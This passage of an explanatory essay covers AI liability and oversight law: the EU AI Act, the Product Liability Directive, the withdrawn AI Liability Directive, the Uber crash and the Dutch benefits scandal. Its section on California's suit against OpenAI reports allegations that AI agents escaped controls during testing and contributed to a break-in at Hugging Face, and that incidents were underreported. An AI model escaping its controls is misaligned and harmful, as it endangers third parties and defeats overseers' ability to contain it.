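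Employers may instead blame the software. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The employer and the software vendor should both be answerable where both contributed to the harm. Otherwise, an applicant who sues them separately could lose both cases.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company can take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system in three ways. It can put its own name on the system, as when a bank sells another company's scoring tool under its own brand. It can modify the system substantially, meaning in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Or it can put a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants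 has probably done this, perhaps without realising that it now needs technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes documentation, information on known limitations and ways the system can fail, and technical access for testing. The amendment also added refusing this help to the breaches that carry the 3% maximum fine.

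However, the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore add one sentence to its terms of use and leave the employer with a provider's duties but no documents. This is reasonable when the employer has ignored a real restriction, but less so if the company's sales staff promote the same chatbot to recruitment departments. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials, so an authority could cite those materials against the company.

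### The new Product Liability Directive

For physical injuries, the biggest change in Europe is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. EU member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, so products sold earlier stay under the old rules.

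The new rules make manufacturers liable even if nobody was careless. The patient has to show only that the pump was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that this injured her. The old directive left it unclear whether software on its own was a product. The new one expressly includes software, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The patient can sue the pump's maker, or the company that supplied the defective model if the pump's maker agreed to include it. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

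Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning could foreseeably affect its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. This largely closes Matthias's gap with regard to compensation. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the pump was safe when sold if the defect came from its own later software update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

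Chambers' *Defective by design* describes the right to obtain evidence as the directive's most significant innovation. In the patient's case, this right would work roughly as follows.

1. She presents enough to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records and the dose shown on the pump.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include logs, test results and earlier complaints. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.
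3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind.
5. If the proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the court must presume the rest.
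6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by showing that someone entered the wrong body weight.

The directive's preamble cites having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty. But the directive does not define "likely" or "excessive", so courts in different countries may apply these words more or less generously. A manufacturer could also give the patient more files than they can make sense of. The court can require the manufacturer to present evidence in an understandable form, which will be important when the evidence is a million lines of logs.

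Manufacturers still have one defence that suits AI developers well. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. A company's own ignorance is not enough, and member states may exclude the defence. A developer might still argue that no existing method could have revealed a rare failure in a large model. If courts accept this argument easily, injured people will lose the cases where the AI is hardest to understand.

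The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Lost money, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so the refused loan applicant gets no compensation under it. In a newer example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and notes that the directive would not change this.

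Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. A volunteer who publishes a model is therefore exempt, but a company that builds that model into a pump is liable for the pump.

The patient's rights depend on whether her country has put the directive into national law by the deadline. A directive binds governments, so she could not invoke it directly against a private company if her country missed the deadline. The country's courts would have to interpret existing law as closely to the directive as they could, and she might have a claim against the government for the delay.

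### Why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

In September 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring ordinary fault claims, including some for lost money or discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the victim proved a relevant fault, such as a failure to follow safety rules, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output.

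The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Some governments and companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later added that a directive would have produced different rules in each country. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the text, blamed lobbying by large technology companies. Virkkunen's point supports a regulation, which applies directly in every country, more than it supports having no rules.

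The proposal had also disappointed people who wanted stronger rights. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts criticism that it protected commercial secrets more than claimants, who still faced a heavy burden in proving what caused the harm. The paper adds that the proposal excluded systems with a human role, which gave companies a reason to say a system had a human in the loop without saying what that person did. The Commission reasoned that harm is easier to trace when a person acts on an AI's advice. This is true when a doctor weighs the advice, but much less so when an official approves everything the system recommends.

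In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and argues for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the political groups that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving the rules.

### California's suit against OpenAI

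A prototype can cause harm before its developer sells anything. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

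Bonta relies on two old, broad laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues under this law that OpenAI endangered the public by running risky experiments without adequate safeguards, whether or not anyone can show a personal loss.

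The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters because it answers the defence that the agents acted unexpectedly. If OpenAI knew that its agents sometimes escaped controls and ran them with weak safeguards anyway, Bonta does not have to show that it could have predicted each command. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the reports and new safeguards it has produced since (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The problem may be hard to solve, since other laboratories have it too, but that also makes ignorance a poor excuse.

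The state wants up to 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe at most 400,000 dollars in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer OpenAI had misled, the total could reach billions of dollars. Bonta also wants any profits from the alleged violations and, perhaps more important, court orders that would force OpenAI to change how it works.

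European law would have offered less in this situation. The AI Act mostly excludes research and testing before release, and the Product Liability Directive exempts manufacturers that never put the product on the market. The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, would have to rely on other national law.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The person held responsible for harm may not be the right one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

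In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found problems that Vasquez, the car's operator, did not control. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and Uber's software waited one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and did little to check whether operators were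 paying attention. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

Uber paid compensation to members of Herzberg's family in a settlement reached within two weeks, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, its employee, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was clearly at fault, so she was not a blameless scapegoat. But she was the only one to face a criminal charge, even though Uber had designed a job that depended on someone watching a mostly reliable machine for hours.

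### Passing liability on by contract

Developers can also pass liability for harm on to deployers in advance. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to this freedom and added that the law does not target those who create and shape AI systems.

Developers usually limit their liability by contract, through a disclaimer of accuracy, a cap on damages and an indemnity, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's losses if a third party sues. For example, a lender might pay 60,000 pounds a year for a scoring tool, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a flaw that only the developer could have found leads to 2 million pounds in claims, the lender bears 1.94 million of it.

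These clauses have limits. UK law bars a business from excluding liability for negligently causing death or injury, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can take away an injured person's claim, though companies can still agree who ultimately pays. Developers sometimes accept liability when it helps sales. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistant if copyright owners sued them. A small council buying benefits software is much less likely to get such a promise.

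The committee wants to hold responsible whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in 1970 for placing liability on the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply. That party will not always be the developer. A developer can test for bias far more cheaply than each of its customers can, but only the lender knows whether its staff have time to read the files. A rule that made developers pay for all harm would weaken the lender's reason to give its staff that time.

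### Strict liability, fault liability and insurance

Suppose a manufacturer's pumps will cause ten serious overdoses a year, each doing 300,000 euros of harm. Extra testing would cost 1 million euros a year and prevent six of the overdoses, or 1.8 million euros of harm, so it is worthwhile. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for all the harm its pumps cause, while under fault liability it pays only if it skipped the tests.

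| Annual cost | Strict liability | Fault liability |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, without the tests | 3 million | 3 million |
| Manufacturer, with the tests | 2.2 million | 1 million |
| Patients, with the tests | None | 1.2 million |

Either rule gives the manufacturer a reason to test, but they differ in who pays for the four overdoses that still happen. Under fault liability the patients pay, so the pump's price leaves out that harm and the manufacturer may sell too many. Under strict liability the price has to cover the harm, which also gives the manufacturer a reason to look for improvements that no court would have thought to require. Opponents of strict liability answer that the manufacturer may also withdraw a pump that helps thousands of people, because it pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit.

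Fault liability also requires a court to decide how much testing is enough. Judges can do this for brakes, where engineers have decades of experience, but there is little agreement on how much testing a new AI model needs. This favours strict liability for developers, who know most about their own systems. The EU directive is only partly strict, because the patient must still show that the pump was defective, and a dispute over whether a safer design was possible can resemble a dispute over fault. Neither rule helps if victims cannot prove their cases. If only one in five could, skipping the tests would cost the manufacturer 600,000 euros in claims, which is less than the tests would cost.

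Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what a company owns. A start-up with 10 million euros can lose no more than that, whether its agent does 20 million euros of damage or 2 billion. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would at least give victims someone able to pay, but its effect on safety depends on how premiums are set. A flat premium removes much of a developer's reason to be careful, whereas an insurer that inspects companies and charges less for better safeguards acts as a kind of private regulator.

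Insurers need data on past losses to set premiums, and AI has a short history. One model may serve thousands of customers, so a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

If an AI system caused a catastrophe that killed millions, no insurer could cover the damages and no court could make the developer pay them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) therefore proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages in proportion to that danger. This would give developers a financial reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. The proposal would require US courts to change their rule that normally reserves punitive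 damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

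## How the requirements depend on one another and on technical safety

Most duties in AI law depend on other duties, so a company can comply with one and still leave people unprotected. For example, a patient injured by an insulin pump can make little use of the Product Liability Directive if nobody kept the pump's logs.

| Requirement | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Information about the case and authority to change the result | The overseer misses errors, or notices them and can't correct them |
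| Contesting a decision | Notice, an explanation and records | The person doesn't know about the decision, doesn't know what to dispute, or can't prove her point |
| Liability | Evidence of what the system did and how it caused the harm | The victim loses even when she is right |
| Disclosure | Someone with the skill, time and power to act on it | The problem is public but continues |

An overseer's authority can also affect whether a system counts as high-risk. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn its output. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

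### Why seeing into a system is not enough

*Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits of transparency and rejects the assumption that anyone who can see how a system works can govern it.

Some of the limits of transparency concern power. A company that doesn't fear embarrassment can carry on after its conduct is exposed, and one that has to publish its records can hide important information among thousands of pages. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and they may lack the time and training to do so.

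A system may also have changed since somebody examined it, and even complete access may not be enough to understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers could inspect everything but still could not say exactly where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend examining the people, rules and institutions around the code as well as the code itself.

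Their article argues from theory and examples, so it does not show how often disclosure fails. They accept that access to code may sometimes be necessary. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports both parts of their view, because inspecting the model revealed something important but would not have revealed the rule that ruined many families.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs and can reclaim it later. For years it falsely accused parents of fraud, stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of people were falsely accused. Most were from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected.

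From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this model, whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty found that applicants without it received higher risk scores and called this racial profiling, as Dutch News reports in *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

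An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, so a human was in the loop. But the official saw only that the score was high, not why. If the screen had shown that citizenship raised the score, a conscientious official could at least have questioned it.

Parents could lodge an objection with the authority and then go to court, but many could not find out which document was missing or what they had supposedly done wrong. Some who obtained their files in 2019 found pages blacked out. Even parents who knew the problem often lost, because the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid contribution or a gap in the paperwork. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld that practice until October 2019.

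The repayment rule limited what better oversight of the model could have achieved. At the time, reclaiming the full amount over a small mistake counted as a correct decision, so a careful reviewer would have found no error in it. Publishing the code would have exposed the citizenship variable but not the rule. Amnesty's own list of answers to common questions, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

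Several bodies eventually held the tax authority to account, with mixed results. The National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families in 2017 but could not order it to change. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and went on to form the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for unlawfully processing nationality data, but such a fine is a weak deterrent because the money stays within the state.

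### Where compensation stands

The government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected there to be several thousand. By June 2026, 44,000 people had received money, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of these people were not victims.

The dispute is about whether the authority notified parents before stopping their benefits. The government treated parents as victims if they had not been sent a letter first, since they would have had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the beginning that many parents treated as victims had received letters and that records of the letters existed. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries blocked the use of those records. Government auditors later found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

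At 30,000 euros or more per person, 20,000 mistaken payments would have cost at least 600 million euros, and nobody has to pay the money back. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings but said it could not give a reliable number without reassessing every file. It had decided to believe parents because it had treated them unfairly before. That reaction was understandable, but Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that ignoring the warnings delayed help for people the state really had wronged.

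The government has finished nearly all the individual assessments, according to its progress letter on 1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). The remaining work is mostly compensation for additional damage. Parents can either tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which works out an amount, or enter their losses on a government website called MijnHerstel.

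Parents can get an offer through the website within a month, but four out of five choose SGH, which takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 for everyone eligible to get an offer by the end of 2027. According to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), some parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim.

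The state may also be liable to affected children. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother from whom the state had reclaimed or withheld large sums over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that the state should have foreseen the family's severe financial distress and weighed the children's interests. The court called the case exceptional, said the ruling does not cover every affected child, and has not yet set the damages. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions about the ruling to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

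### An example in numbers

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions with the help of a model, and 5% of them are wrong. Overseers check the decisions first, and the people affected can then contest them. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes an error | 5% | 500 |
| An overseer detects it | 40% | 200 |
| She is able to act on it | 90% | 180 corrected, 320 left |
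| The affected person receives notice | 80% of the 320 | 256 |
| The person contests the decision | 10% | 25.6 |
| The records are good enough | 70% | 17.9 |
| The challenge succeeds | 80% | 14.3 corrected |

About 306 wrong decisions remain. In general, the number is

R = N · e · (1 − d · a) · (1 − n · c · r · s)

where N is the number of decisions and e is the error rate. The overseers' part of the formula contains the share of errors they detect (d) and the share of detected errors they can act on (a). The last bracket contains the rates for notice (n), contesting (c), sufficient records (r) and success (s).

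| Change | Wrong decisions remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 306 |
| The model's error rate falls by half | 153 |
| Overseers detect 70% of errors | 177 |
| Everyone who receives notice contests | 177 |
| Overseers have no authority to act | 478 |
| Notice, contesting, records or success falls to zero | 320 |

Halving the model's error rate helps most in this example because it leaves fewer errors for every later check. Contesting corrects only 14 decisions, mainly because so few people do it. Having everyone who received notice contest would help about as much as raising the overseers' detection rate to 70%.

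The rates for contesting multiply, so if any one of them is zero, contesting corrects no decisions. For example, if the office keeps no records, 320 wrong decisions remain even if notices improve and more people complain. Similarly, training overseers to detect 70% of errors achieves nothing if the office doesn't let them change anything.

Even with the complaints route closed, a regulator could still find errors by sampling the office's decisions, which matters for people who never learn that a decision about them was wrong. The example is also based on the assumption that every error harms someone who would want to contest it, but a person who wrongly receives a benefit is unlikely to complain.

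Finally, the calculation leaves out mistakes by the overseers. If they wrongly reversed 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they would create 190 new errors, more than the 180 they corrected.

### Why the rates may change together

The comparisons assume that changing one rate leaves the others unchanged. This is doubtful because people tend to watch a reliable system less closely. If the model's error rate fell by half and the overseers' detection rate fell from 40% to 20% as a result, about 196 wrong decisions would remain instead of 153.

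The better model would still be an improvement even if the overseers stopped detecting anything, since 239 wrong decisions would remain, compared with 306 at the start. But if their detection rate fell below about 29%, the office would have done better to keep the old model and raise detection to 70%.

A single cause can also lower more than one rate. A missing payment record may stop an overseer from noticing an error and later stop the applicant from proving it. People who move often or read the official language poorly may be less likely both to receive a notice and to contest it. If an office measures each rate across all its cases and multiplies the rates together, it could therefore overestimate how many errors it corrects. It can avoid this by measuring each rate only among the cases that reached that step.

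### Where the requirements conflict

Some requirements work against each other even when an organisation meets all of them. Naming an overseer gives victims someone to question, but it can also shield the provider if the overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she couldn't control. A fair rule would let a company blame its overseer only after showing that she had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm.

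Liability can make manufacturers less candid in testing as well as in incident reports. Courts can presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but that helps less if the manufacturer never ran a test that would have produced it.

Openness can also help people game a system. If a benefits office announced that it checks every claim for more than 25 hours of childcare a week, a dishonest claimant would claim 24. The office therefore has a good reason to keep that number from the public, but not from an auditor or a court. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to hide factors that people can't easily change, such as nationality, or factors they would change by doing what the office wants, such as paying a bill on time. A family accused of fraud also needs to know which document is missing, and telling them reveals little about how the office chooses whom to check.

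### A model of liability and oversight

Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models another dependency, in which the size of the contractually agreed damages that courts enforce affects whether companies maintain effective oversight.

Suppose an accounting firm sells AI-written audits and says its accountants can catch the AI's mistakes. The client can't tell from the audit whether this is true. The firm can make its claim believable by promising to pay if the work fails, because the promise would be too expensive for a firm without capable staff.

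The payment has to be larger than the loss, since the client cannot prove every failure. If a failure costs her 100,000 euros and she can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise 200,000 for each proven one to cover her losses on average. If she can prove 80%, 125,000 is enough. Proof is harder when the firm and whoever checks its work use the same AI model, because both may make the same mistake. The firm or its insurer must also be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

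English courts refuse to enforce a damages clause that is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would accept the upkeep of human expertise as such an interest, but only where promises are already large enough to show which firms have it. This creates a loop, which Bauer writes as

m′ = 1 + λ · F(m)

Here m is the multiple of the loss that firms expect courts to enforce, F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, λ is the extra that courts allow when they recognise the interest, and m′ is the multiple that firms expect next.

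With Bauer's figures for England, where λ is 3, expectations settle at either 1, which is plain compensation, or 4, with a tipping point at 1.77. If insurers withdrew and firms could pay only 1.5 times the loss, expectations would fall below the tipping point within three periods, then drop to 1 and stay there even after insurance returned. But if insurance returned after one period, expectations would recover.

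A proof checker has verified the logic behind this irreversibility, but the assumptions could still be false. Bauer knows of no court that has ruled on whether maintaining human expertise is a legitimate interest, and a single judgment rejecting it would undo the English result. The value of λ comes from one English dispute in which the court upheld a default interest rate four times the normal rate. Other reasonable values put the tipping point anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.2. Firms may also avoid the problem by writing the payment as a price adjustment, which English courts do not review as a penalty. Bauer runs a compliance firm and discloses this interest in the paper.

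A more basic objection is that Bauer treats a liability promise as the only way to certify that people can catch an AI's mistakes. A regulator or client could instead plant errors and count how many the accountants find. Such tests cover only the mistakes the testers think of, but they would make the loop matter much less. The link between proof and payment does not depend on the loop. It gives companies a practical reason to keep good logs, because a capable firm has to promise less when a client can prove more of its failures.

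### The technical work behind each duty

Each duty depends on technical work that may not have been done yet for a given system. For example, a law requiring effective oversight of a model doesn't make the model's errors visible.

| Duty | Technical work it presupposes | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating how accurate a system is | Tests on data similar to that in real use | Use the system only in conditions that somebody has tested |
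| Explaining a decision | A way to check that the explanation is faithful | Use a simpler model, such as a points formula |
| Catching errors | Displays or warnings that make errors noticeable, tested with planted mistakes | Use the system only where people can reverse its mistakes cheaply |
| Stopping an agent safely | A stop control outside the agent and a way to undo unfinished work | Give the agent no power to take irreversible actions |
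| Monitoring an agent's intentions | Readable reasoning or reliable checks on its internal calculations | Limit the agent to short tasks and few permissions |
| Providing evidence | Logs of inputs, versions, outputs and reviewers' actions | Do not use the system for decisions that people may need to contest |

EU law requires AI-generated content to be marked only as far as this is technically feasible. That is tolerable for watermarks, since an unmarked holiday picture does little harm, but it would be a bad rule for oversight of systems that decide benefits or insulin doses. If nobody knows how to make oversight of such a system effective, the organisation should narrow the system's use until the remaining safeguards are enough, or not deploy it. Ben Green's demand for evidence before deployment makes sense here because the organisation can run the tests and the people affected usually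 can't.

The strongest argument against this is that people make mistakes too. Suppose caseworkers without the model would get 8% of the 10,000 decisions wrong, or 800. With the model and its imperfect safeguards, 306 are wrong, so refusing to use it would harm almost 500 more people.

That comparison is the right one, but the total doesn't show who bears the errors. If non-citizens make up a tenth of applicants and half of the 306 errors concern them, about 15% of decisions about non-citizens are wrong, compared with less than 2% of decisions about other applicants. If the caseworkers' mistakes were spread evenly across all applicants, non-citizens would have been better off without the model. An office therefore has to compare error rates by group, as well as how serious and reversible the errors are, before it can say that deployment does less harm.

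An organization can sometimes still do a task without deploying a model. The Dutch tax authority, for example, could have chosen applications for review at random. It would probably have found fewer inaccurate claims per check, but it would not have singled out parents without Dutch citizenship. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.
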